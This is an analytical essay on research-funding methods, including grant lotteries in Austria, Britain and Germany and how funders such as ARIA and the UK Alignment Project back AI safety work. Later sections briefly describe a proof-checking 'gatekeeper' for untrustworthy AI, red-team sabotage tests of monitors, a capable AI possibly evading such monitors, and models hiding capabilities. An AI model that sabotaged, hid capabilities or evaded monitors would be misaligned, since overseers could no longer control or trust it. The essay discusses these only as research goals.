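The grants range from €50,000 to €175,000 and last up to two years, according to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*. FWF tells applicants that the "courage to fail" matters more than the chance of success. Applicants write a seven-page proposal that must not reveal who they are. FWF wants to take risks with projects without endangering anyone's career, so applicants must hold at least a half-time research post that the grant doesn't pay for, and they can't use the money to employ doctoral students.

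Vingre works for Technopolis, the consultancy that FWF hired to evaluate the program. The full evaluation, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, describes four steps:

1. Two members of FWF's scientific board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to an international jury, where two jurors review each one.
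2. Jurors may also pick up proposals with lower averages. FWF lists separately those on which the two board members differed by more than two points. In a recent call with about 220 proposals, 50 to 60 had a high enough average and about 10 were on the list of disagreements.
3. The jury meets, decides which proposals are worth funding and chooses its favorites for immediate funding.
4. The board draws about the same number of winners from the other worthy proposals, using sealed letters. FWF doesn't tell the winners whether they owe their grant to the jury or to the draw.

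FWF awards about half of these grants by lottery. It received 1,135 applications in five calls between 2020 and 2025 and funded 107, or about 9%.

### Past citations and novelty

Vingre and her co-authors conclude that the draw made awards depend less on applicants' past citations and more on the novelty of their earlier work. They estimated how applicants' earlier papers were related to the chance of funding, separately for proposals outside the draw and those in it. The table shows how the chance changed when each measure of those papers rose by one standard deviation.

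| Measure of the applicant's earlier papers | Proposals outside the draw | Proposals in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, adjusted for field | 0.2 points lower (not significant) | 15.8 points lower |
| Unusual combinations of fields | 2.0 points lower | 10.5 points higher |
| Disruption of earlier work | 0.4 points lower (not significant) | 52.6 points higher (weakly significant) |
| Difference in wording from earlier research | 2.0 points lower (weakly significant) | 3.3 points higher (not significant) |
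| Citations in policy documents | 38.0 points lower | 30.9 points lower (not significant) |

A fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, so the last column can't show that the draw favored applicants with few citations or unusual records. Few proposals reached the draw, so some of the pattern may be luck, and Vingre and colleagues describe these results as indicative for that reason. How they prepared the data may also have contributed to it. For anyone who ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, they kept only the first successful application, which would remove the earlier losses of people who lost one draw and won later. Some of the figures also can't be taken literally, since a program that funds 9% of applications can't reduce a typical applicant's chance by 38 percentage points.

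A draw can still change what a funder supports, because it replaces the choices the jury would have made next. If the jury would have chosen the more conventional proposals in the pool, a draw will fund more of the unusual ones. FWF could test this with little extra effort by asking the jury to rank the whole pool before the draw, then comparing the winners with its top-ranked proposals.

The middle column has more evidence about anonymity. Past citations made almost no difference to the board's and jury's decisions, as one would expect when reviewers can't see names. However, applicants whose earlier papers combined fields in unusual ways did slightly worse. Hiding names may have removed the advantage of a reputation without making reviewers more favorable to unusual ideas.

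The draw doesn't seem to have made the portfolio riskier either. In a survey, 57% of the applicants whom the jury funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those whose proposals entered the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 30 people in the first group and 39 in the second answered, so the difference between them could easily be chance, but the survey doesn't support the idea that the jury picked the safe projects and left the risky ones to the draw.

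The wording of the call probably mattered more than the draw. Among the winners, 89% said a major reason they applied was the chance to test a high-risk idea with a small grant, and 48% said the call had prompted an entirely new idea. The draw can't have had much influence on what people proposed, because only 60% of the winners and 48% of the unfunded applicants who answered knew about it when they applied.

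### A wider spread of results

A program that takes risks should produce more very good and very poor results than an ordinary one. Vingre and colleagues therefore compared 1000 Ideas with FWF's standard project grants, which last four years, have no fixed upper limit and go to about 23% of applicants. They measured the spread of citations in the years after the funding decision, adjusted for field, year and each author's usual citation level.

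Among funded researchers, the standard deviation was 3.01 in 1000 Ideas and 2.45 in the standard program, a difference of 23%. This is the main evidence that 1000 Ideas supports riskier research. But the rejected applicants differed almost as much, with standard deviations of 2.97 and 2.52. The evaluators disregarded this second gap because it was not statistically significant, and concluded that the wider spread came from the funding. A simpler reading is that 1000 Ideas attracted researchers whose results vary more, whether or not they win. Within 1000 Ideas, the spread was only about 1% wider for winners than for rejected applicants, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter.

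On average, winning a grant had no clear effect on citations, disruption or patents, compared with either rejected applicants or winners of standard grants. Winners' later papers did combine fields in more unusual ways, which is plausible because the grants paid for projects of that kind. But this effect can't be attributed to the lottery itself, because the analysis counts outright winners and winners of the draw together, and the standard grants also differ in size, length and review.

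The survey also asked winners whether they had experienced a failure, such as a main hypothesis that the data did not support. Vingre's summary reports that about a quarter of awardees failed to achieve their original aims, while the full evaluation reports 21% of 56 respondents. Another 45% were still working on their projects. Excluding them, about 12 of 31 respondents, or nearly two in five, had failed in this sense. Nobody asked holders of standard grants the same question, so it is unclear whether this rate is high. Many of them would probably also report that a main hypothesis had been wrong.

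Failed projects could still produce something useful. One researcher's method wasn't advanced enough to answer the original question, but the researcher improved it during the project. About a third of the winners agreed that negative or inconclusive results were hard to publish, while nearly half disagreed.

Among winners, 56% also said their project would not have happened without the program. That may overstate the program's effect, because only 37% of unfunded applicants said they would drop their idea. The rest would apply again or look for money elsewhere, sometimes with a smaller or less daring version. Many finalists for NIH's Pioneer Award similarly found a way to continue.

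Estimates of later funding vary even more. In a monitoring database, winners reported €47.5 million in further grants, nearly three times the €16.3 million FWF spent. But in the survey, 12 winners reported just over €6.2 million. The database may include large grants only loosely connected to the original project. FWF has accepted the evaluators' advice to continue 1000 Ideas as a separate program with anonymous review. It describes the draw only as a possibility, and its planned improvements depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

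### More applicants at the British Academy

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its Small Research Grants by lottery in 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality standard, and all that pass enter the draw. About 60% pass in each round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

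Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70% after the switch to partial randomisation, from roughly 600 a round to over 1,100 in the latest. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared this rise with applications to the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, and estimated that the change brought in about 500 additional applicants a year. Emond works for the Academy. The comparison makes it less likely that demand for research money was growing everywhere, but it can't show what attracted the additional applicants.

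The change in applicants' ethnicity was larger than the change in their universities:

| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British researchers | 13%, then 19% | 11%, then 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers | 3%, then 4% | 2%, then 3% |
| Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or independent | Not given | 85%, then 87% |

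The Academy says that a draw is less open to unconscious bias, but nearly all of the improvement came from changes in who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change, and the gap for Black researchers stayed at one point. Because the draw is random, the remaining gaps must reflect the quality check, chance or rounding.

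The additional applicants also made the competition harder. If the Academy had 200 grants to give in each round, a rise from 600 to 1,100 applications would cut the success rate from a third to 18% and increase the number of refusals from 400 to 900. About 460 of those 900 applicants would have passed the quality check. The Fellows' total work would also grow unless they spent 45% less time on each application. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says that the trial has reduced the burden on reviewers, but the published figures don't include the hours they spent.

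The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and three years were too few to judge the research. Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, who also worked on the New Zealand trial, are helping to analyze it. Several hundred people enter each draw, so the trial should give a much more precise estimate of how a small grant affects a researcher. Like the New Zealand trial, it won't show whether a draw chooses better projects than experts would.

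### Women's success in two German schemes

In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, added a lottery to Experiment!, its program for daring early-stage ideas. The jury chose its favorites, and the foundation then drew another 15 to 20 winners from the acceptable proposals while its legal officer supervised. FWF later adopted much the same arrangement.

Before 2017, women submitted one in six of the successful proposals. With the draw, they submitted one in four, which matched their share of applicants, according to the Volkswagen Foundation. More women also applied in the program's last rounds, which may explain part of the increase. Comparing the jury's choices with the winners drawn from the same pool in the same year would separate the two explanations.

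Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reported that grant recipients also thought the lottery helped niche subjects. Juries tend to come from large disciplines and may not appreciate work in small ones, though a jury must still approve such work before it enters the draw.

The second German scheme, Freiraum, holds its draw before any expert review. It is an annual program of the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education and pays for projects in university teaching, not research. About 280,000 people in Germany are eligible. In 2022, Freiraum's first year, the foundation accepted applications in the order they arrived, according to the Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods*. In 2023 it began asking for an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation checks eligibility, draws 500 applicants and invites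 them to write full proposals, which reviewers judge.

Luebber, Krach and colleagues found in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that more women applied and won after the change, and that the estimated economic cost of the competition fell. Times Higher Education reported in *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* that the number of female applicants rose by 10% and women's chance of success by almost a quarter.

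Before the lottery, however, the foundation had accepted applications in order of arrival. This favors people who can start writing immediately, which may be harder for those with children or heavy teaching duties. Ending that system could have helped women even without a draw, and so could the shorter first form. A funder that already gives everyone the same deadline should expect a smaller change.

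Holding the draw before the full application saves time for applicants and reviewers. Suppose 2,000 people want to apply and a full proposal takes five days. They would spend 10,000 days if all of them wrote one. If each instead spends a quarter of a day on an expression of interest and a draw selects 500 to write proposals, the total falls to 3,000 days, and reviewers have a quarter as many proposals to read. Times Higher Education's *Research grant simulator says funding lotteries are best* describes a simulation in which this kind of early draw was also more cost-effective than NIH's R01 process, the European Research Council's two stages or the Swiss draw among close proposals. Such estimates count the time saved, but a funder also has to consider the outstanding proposals that are never written because the applicants lost the draw. That loss may be acceptable for small teaching projects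 but much less so in a field where only a few people have a promising idea.

### Objections from applicants and reviewers

In 2023 the University of Leeds used a draw for an internal fund to improve its research culture, meaning the conditions in which researchers work. Reviewers rejected 14 of the 26 new applications and approved 6 outright because they met all six criteria. The other 6 had met five and entered the draw, but the first one drawn used up the money. Davies and Ingram's study of the fund, *Sceptics and champions*, therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a lottery. Its value is in the comments it collected from 12 applicants, 7 reviewers and 5 organizers.

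One reviewer was upset that the best proposals had lost to others that were merely good enough. Some applicants objected that a funder should be able to justify its decisions, and that a draw makes things easier for reviewers but worse for applicants. Four of the 12 were not at all convinced by the university's reasons for the draw, including two who had won funding. Others welcomed the draw, and one found it helpful to know that a rejection might be bad luck.

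Part of the first complaint comes from asking reviewers only for a yes or no, when several wanted a "partially" option or a scale. One organizer also worried that a very good idea in a clumsy application might meet five criteria while a weaker but well-presented idea met all six.

A draw also ignores how projects fit together and what is already known. If two of four acceptable proposals would do almost the same experiment and the funder draws two winners, there is a one-in-six chance that it funds both. ARPA-E's directors departed from reviewers' scores partly to get a range of approaches. Experts can provide some of that range before a draw by removing duplicates or by sorting proposals into topics and drawing from each. Vingre and colleagues also recommend that someone monitor the portfolio's balance. These steps don't help if the experts can't judge the ideas. Reviewers for 1000 Ideas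 said that proposals outside their own subject often looked more exciting because they couldn't see the weaknesses as easily.

Some Leeds participants feared that a draw would remove helpful biases as well as harmful ones, since reviewers sometimes give inexperienced researchers the benefit of the doubt. The university planned to check the winners' diversity and repeat the draw if it favored a privileged group. It never needed to, but selection is no longer random if a funder redraws until it likes the result.

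Acceptance of lotteries depends on who is asked and what the grant is for. In Austria, 81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants thought a draw was acceptable for 1000 Ideas, compared with 97% and 85% for anonymity. About half of each group also thought a draw increased the risk of funding poor projects. Many were more doubtful about using one for larger grants, where the applicant's record and ability to carry out the work matter more. These surveys covered only researchers, but critics who call a lottery an irresponsible use of public funds are concerned about taxpayers, who provide much of the money. Awareness of the draw is also low, and people who learn about it only after losing may feel deceived.

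There is little sign so far that lotteries make applicants careless. Most applicants surveyed in Austria, like most in an earlier New Zealand survey, said the draw had not affected how they prepared their proposals or how long they spent on them. However, many of the Austrians had not known about the draw. At Leeds, seven of 12 applicants said the draw had not influenced their decision to apply, and the three who said it had found it discouraging. The British Academy's steady pass rate also suggests that its additional applicants were not much weaker, provided the Fellows kept to the same standard.

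Applicants who lose a draw may put less effort into resubmitting. Among Austrian applicants who lost the draw and resubmitted, 41% changed nothing or made only superficial revisions, and 10% revised extensively. This is a sensible response to bad luck, but it means proposals improve less between rounds than they might after detailed criticism.

Reviewers at Leeds saved less time than the university had hoped. Of seven reviewers, four said they had spent as long as they would have in an ordinary competition, and three had too little experience to compare. The organizers found the round easier to run. They needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, and all of them finished, while 15 reviews were left incomplete in the previous round. But Leeds had also begun assigning reviewers to work in pairs, which may explain the improvement better than the draw does.

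## AI safety funders that already use these methods

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine, energy and defense. Some funders of AI safety research already use the same methods, though their field is younger and changes faster. AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, which they call alignment, and to limit the damage when the systems don't. Some study the mathematics of learning, some experiment on existing AI models, and others build software to check or contain what an AI system does.

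### Project grants from the Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes project grants through its Alignment Project. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first grants, for 60 projects across eight countries, in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. At most 7.5% of applications therefore succeeded, compared with about 9% at Austria's 1000 Ideas programme and 16.1% of new R01 applications in 2015.

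The project has more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. If all the money went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be about £450,000. The true average may be lower, because the institute planned a second round for the summer of 2026. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

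The project also offers computing and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. A study comparing winners with rejected applicants would therefore measure the effect of the whole package, and a funder offering only money should expect a smaller effect.

Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services contribute too, so AI companies are helping pay for research into the safety of their own products. Applicants might hesitate to propose work that could embarrass a sponsor. The project's wide range of sponsors, including governments and charities, gives some protection against this, as does its advisory board, which includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

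It is too early to judge what the 60 projects have achieved. The figures in the government's announcement, for money, projects and countries, measure the program's size. If the institute keeps the reviewers' scores and tracks what the applicants do next, the 740 or more refused applications could later serve as a comparison group, particularly those that narrowly missed a grant.

### ARIA and the idea of a gatekeeper

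Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved much further from the usual project grant. ARIA's *General FAQs* (2024) describes it as a public body with £800 million and a high degree of independence in spending it. Like DARPA, ARIA hires program directors for short terms and lets each design a program. One of these programs, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

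Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". His thesis, published in early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work where mistakes are dangerous, such as in power grids, under mathematical guarantees of safety. A successful demonstration would help persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks what another AI may do. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

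For a power grid, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including its uncertainties.
2. They write a specification that defines what counts as safe. It might set an upper limit on how much the AI's actions can raise the chance of a blackout, compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system produces a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification when it operates in the modeled grid.
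4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the gatekeeper doesn't let the controller act.

The method depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrustworthy AI can search for the proof, because checking will expose a false one. But the proof covers only what the engineers included in their model. If they left out the effect of a heat wave on power lines, a valid proof doesn't show that the controller is safe during one.

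Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. The first would build the mathematical language and software for models and proofs, the second would train AI systems to use them, and the third would try the method in real industries. The table lists the main calls for proposals, including a cybersecurity call that was not in the original plan.

| Part of the program | What ARIA planned | What happened |
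|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million in the first year for 10 to 16 projects | ARIA funded 22 teams, of which 15 were active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
| Software tools and interfaces | £14.2 million for 3 to 6 teams | The work continued with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | Planning grants for up to 5 teams, then £18 million for one nonprofit | ARIA canceled the £18 million award in November 2025 |
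| Applications in industry | Two phases | Nine teams began the first phase in 2025, and ARIA dropped the second in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million for 3 to 6 teams and a separate team of attackers | ARIA announced eight projects with £22 million |

The planned figures for theory and software come from two Innovate UK Business Connect notices, *Safeguarded AI* (2024) and *ARIA* (2025). The nine industry teams, two of them led by Oxford researchers, appear in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

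ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists theory teams that mostly work at universities, some of them in Italy and Estonia, but two are led by independent researchers and others belong to a small company and a nonprofit. The teams were trying several mathematical approaches to the same problem, like the competing teams that DARPA managers back. The seven "closed" projects may have ended on schedule or been stopped early, so their number doesn't measure how readily ARIA ends projects.

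### Two cancellations and a new director

The machine-learning award would have taken about 30% of the budget. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams enough money for one or two people to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would then have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, reporting its progress against technical milestones.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before those proposals were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized he could do that, but he quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

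His reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected when he designed the program. Over the previous year, each leading model had exceeded his predictions, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, also suggested faster progress than he had expected. He now expected commercial models to acquire many of the needed skills without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. ARIA moved the £18 million to the software tools.

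ARPA-E's directors usually cut projects because they missed milestones, while ARIA canceled an award before anyone had won it because events elsewhere had made the work less useful. A funder that had promised the money for several years, as HHMI does, could not have done this. But applicants had already spent months on the competition, and researchers who remember this may put less effort into the next one or want more of their costs paid in advance.

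Whether Dalrymple was right depends on what commercial models can do by the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks that offers some early support. Each task gave a language model a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof that it met the specification. Models with no special training for this succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These results are encouraging for software but are weaker evidence about harder parts of the original plan, such as modeling a power grid well enough to trust the proof.

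ARIA then dropped the second phase of industrial applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the first phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, when developers might still have kept the most dangerous systems from the public. ARIA concluded that developers had made such systems openly available anyway. The first-phase teams would finish their projects, and a few with exceptional progress might receive extensions.

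In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would now help society withstand the effects of advanced AI, starting with software that attackers can't break into. It has dropped, at least for now, an important part of its original argument, that a good demonstration would change how governments and companies release AI. They might not change this even if the mathematics succeeded completely.

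By then Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), he had led the program for almost three years. ARIA normally appoints directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and it presents the handover as an example of how fixed terms bring in new people and ideas. But Ammann had helped run the program since before it began, so ARIA kept her knowledge of the teams but got a less independent view of the plan.

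Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive at about the same time, in February 2026. She had earlier led a DARPA program called HACMS, which showed that software with mathematical proofs of correctness could resist determined attackers in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. With its new cybersecurity work, ARIA is trying to do the same at a much larger scale with the help of AI.

### Proofs, attackers and eight-week cycles

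The program now has two technical areas, tools and applications. The theory teams are looking for a common mathematical language for very different systems, from computer chips to medical devices. Other teams are building a database for many AI agents to use at once, which would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof. A third group is developing ways to help people write specifications and find errors in them, because mistakes in specifications become the main danger once a machine checks the proofs. Who decides how much risk a specification should allow is also a social question, and ARIA has funded work on how to consult the people affected.

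The applications area tests whether the tools are useful. Proving software correct by hand is slow. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA hopes AI can make such proofs fast enough for ordinary security software.

Under the May 2026 call, each "blue team" of typically two to four people receives about £2.5 million to £3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it is secure. A separate "red team", which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break in and reports what it did. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. There is time for at most eight cycles between September 2026 and November 2027.

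These cycles provide the quick feedback that helps explorers in Manso's theory, and they let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves. A fixed plan written in 2026 would commit a team to whatever seemed ambitious that year. As with DARPA's reviews, teams may choose easy targets. The main safeguard is that ARIA approves each target, which works only if the program staff can tell which targets are actually hard.

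The red team also gives the program an outside test. If an attacker breaks into a verified firewall, something was clearly missing from the proof or its assumptions. Under the original plan, no such test existed for whether gatekeepers would make the world's most advanced AI safe. The cybersecurity work fits the conditions that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues set for the DARPA model much better than the original thesis did, because it has a practical mission and measurable goals. But ARIA gained these partly by changing what the program set out to do. Some of the eight projects are still directly about AI, including work on containing AI agents, while others protect ordinary software, such as code on millions of Android devices.

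### What ARIA took from DARPA

ARIA's directors have about as much power over selection as those at ARPA-E. Under ARIA's rules (ARIA, 2024), applicants first send a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal. The director and at least three experts, two of them from outside the agency, then review each full proposal. The experts score it on each criterion and overall, but ARIA doesn't average the scores, and no expert can advance or reject an applicant. After meeting with the reviewers, the director recommends a set of projects that work well together, defends the choice to colleagues and sends it to the chief executive for approval.

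The cybersecurity call was faster still. Applicants wrote a single proposal of up to five pages by July 1, 2026, and ARIA planned to decide by July 31. It also left the competition open for later applicants, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists October 31 as the next deadline. In a field that changes within months, quick decisions and frequent deadlines may matter as much as who makes the decision, since a good idea doesn't have to wait a year for the next round.

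Several other features come from DARPA: a technical goal set by the director, competing approaches, short terms, regular meetings between teams and the freedom to redirect money. The cancellations show that ARIA's directors can use that freedom in practice. ARIA's formal rules are more cautious than DARPA's, because DARPA managers don't have to consult outside reviewers.

DARPA is close to a large customer, the US armed forces, which can buy what its programs produce. ARIA has no such customer, so it has to persuade software companies and the operators of power and water systems to adopt verified software. It has gathered a group of likely users to advise the teams and may give extra money to teams that are close to deployment. If a team does nothing to commercialize or deploy its software within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the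 code. It also requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs, so others should be able to use these even if the software fails commercially.

The program has published more about its activity than its results so far. One industrial team interviewed over 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified where safeguarded AI might help. That is useful groundwork, but the team was still working with companies to build and test products. In her thesis, Ammann defines success as credible demonstrations on important systems and a set of tools that makes them possible. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the program closes, which is reasonable for this kind of research but will make the program's effect very hard to trace.

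None of these measures uses a comparison group. ARIA could readily create one, because its reviewers score every full proposal and its directors can ignore the scores. It could repeat Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E and also follow the rejected applicants, which that study did not do. Eight cybersecurity projects and 22 theory teams would be too few to show much on their own, but ARIA could combine them with projects from other programs it runs under the same rules.

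Giving directors this much freedom has also brought complaints about accountability. In *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers report on a joint investigation with the *Guardian* into awards across the agency. In one case, ARIA gave £10.9 million to an American venture capital firm, Pillar VC, to run fellowships for AI researchers, one day after the firm had set up a British subsidiary. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, questioned how such awards met ARIA's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA answered that more than 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts with foreign organizations bring skills and benefits back to the country. The dispute is about who received the money and doesn't show that the directors chose poor research. But an agency that relies on personal judgment has less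 evidence to offer than one that ranks its applicants when someone asks why a particular firm won.

### Fellowships and regranting

Private funders of AI safety have used smaller versions of the other methods. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded people rather than projects through its AI Fellowship. As with HHMI, any later success of the fellows could reflect how they were selected rather than the funding. Losing finalists would be a useful comparison group, as they were for NIH's Pioneer Award.

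Another method is regranting, in which a funder gives several people each a budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund, an online funding platform, works this way, and so do the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants. Regrantors have similar power to what NSF's officers had over small grants, but may use it more boldly because they have no career at the agency to protect.

Regranting suits a small field in one respect, because regrantors may already know who is working on what and can act before there is a formal proposal. But it also favors researchers they happen to know. In a field where a few hundred people might apply to a large round, someone outside the regrantors' circle may never be considered, and there will be no rejected application to show it. To check for this, a funder could ask regrantors to record every request and every project they seriously considered,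 then compare their choices with those of a panel that read the same list.

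## Which findings apply to early-stage AI safety research

HHMI's results came from established biologists whom researchers followed for about a decade. ARPA-E's came from engineering projects with numerical targets, and most lottery results came from funders that had more acceptable proposals than they could fund. Early-stage AI safety research often lacks these conditions. A typical project might be led by someone two years out of university and look for signs that a model is hiding its capabilities, using models that will be out of date before the grant ends. A funder therefore needs to check what each finding depended on before relying on it.

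### Long awards to people

The HHMI finding only partly applies, because HHMI chose scientists who already ran laboratories and had outstanding publication records. Few AI safety researchers have a comparable record, since many are new to the subject. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million in 2025, invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" its topics. A seven-year award to such a person would be a bet on unproven ability, and HHMI's results don't show how often such bets succeed.

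A funder could look for established scientists in other fields instead. *Industrializing a small field* argues that AI safety has done little to recruit senior people. It contrasts this with the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush got authority and money from President Roosevelt and personally recruited the academics who mobilized the country's physicists. A senior computer scientist who moves into AI safety resembles an HHMI investigator more than a recent graduate does. But HHMI investigators changed direction only somewhat more than the control group, so their results are a poor guide to how scientists do after changing fields.

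FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does AI safety research and makes grants. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it can't evaluate more people. This saves work but excludes anyone the nominators don't know.

Many grants to individuals in AI safety are much shorter than HHMI's. *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, a discussion among effective altruists, whose movement pays for much of this research, puts the usual length at about 12 months. One commenter points out that because funding decisions are slow, researchers have to apply months before the money runs out, and so need something to show after about six months. Under Manso's theory, such an early test discourages exploration. Another commenter applied too late, got a rejection and had to stop safety research for a while.

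One supporter of short grants argues that a funder who promises a senior person $300,000 over three years can't give the later years' money to a better newcomer. Some funders also can't promise money for several years, because their donors give year by year and complain if money sits unspent. Others reply that short grants drive away people who need a steady income, such as parents and people with mortgages.

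Neither side has evidence from AI safety. Myers and Tham's survey suggests that longer grants may not lead to bolder AI safety work, because they made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. An independent researcher with a three-year grant, like an untenured professor, has no permanent job. Longer grants might still be worthwhile if they keep good people in the field.

Another commenter proposes giving promising people a basic income for several years, so that they don't have to choose work that is easy to explain. If a project must be in the top tenth both for impact and for how easily a funder can understand it, and the two are unrelated, only one project in a hundred qualifies. This is a good argument for letting researchers choose their own work. But it makes choosing the researchers harder, because a funder who can't judge someone's work has little other evidence to use,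 whereas HHMI could ask eminent scientists in the same field.

Some kinds of research may also need more than money and freedom. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that some alignment work depends on the most advanced models and a great deal of computing power, which independent researchers often lack. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since it does such work itself. If the argument is right, a long award would need to include access to models.

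### Grant length when forecasts disagree

HHMI investigators pulled ahead of the control group only after four or five years. If an AI safety award made in late 2026 followed the same pattern, its benefits would begin to appear around 2031. Forecasters disagree widely about what AI will be like by then.

In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a more demanding version in October 2032. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was more skeptical. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence, strictly defined, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent test results suggest this expert is substantially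 underestimating progress.

These forecasts also change quickly. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Metaculus forecasters in May 2023 expected weak general AI in 2026, whereas two years earlier they had expected it around 2040. The forecast date has since moved back out by about two years. A funder that had planned its grants around any of these forecasts would soon have had to reconsider.

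Some funders have already acted on shorter AI timelines. Dalrymple told ARIA that shorter timelines were one reason to choose software security, where results come sooner. Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that it changed its approach to grants as its own timelines shortened.

Rapid change in AI weakens the case for HHMI's patience but strengthens the case for its freedom, because plans go out of date. Ammann cites an AI model that rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A project grant that pays a programmer to do similar work by hand for two years could look badly designed within months, while a researcher with HHMI's freedom could switch to other work.

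Long projects are less attractive if their results may come too late to affect how people build AI. If each year of delay carries a 15% chance of this, a result five years away is worth 44% as much as the same result today, and a result one year away is worth 85%. The five-year project's result would have to be nearly twice as valuable as the one-year project's to make it the better choice. If the chance is only 3% a year, the five-year result keeps 86% of its value, and HHMI's timescale is much less of a problem.

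A funder can offer some security without promising seven years of funding. The commenters on longer grants suggest a notice period, monthly payments that continue by default, or a taper in which a $1 million grant is followed by an automatic $200,000 the next year. The taper resembles HHMI's two years of support for investigators who lose their appointments, and would add at most a fifth to the cost. Monthly payments would give researchers frequent feedback, which in Manso's theory helps those exploring new approaches, but only if the funder doesn't stop paying after the first failed experiment.

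### Programs with a testable goal

The DARPA model applies to the parts of AI safety where a program manager can define a test of success in advance. For example, a program could fund a monitoring system that must catch 99% of a red team's sabotage attempts while wrongly stopping fewer than 1% of ordinary actions. Nobody can define a similar test for controlling an AI far more capable than today's, because there is no such system to run it on. Even measurable targets can mislead, since a monitor that stops every attack a human red team invents may miss the ones a more capable AI would think of.

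ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set two goals that differ in how easily a program director can measure progress. The director can test every few months whether a controller balances an electricity grid, but can't run a similar test of progress toward a scientific consensus about the right way to develop AI.

Some alignment research may be at too early a stage for DARPA's model. *AICRAFT* describes a small alignment project that DARPA funds. Its author told a critical reader that DARPA classes the work as fundamental science, the same category as NSF grants. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider DARPA's usual methods a poor fit for basic research with no application in view.

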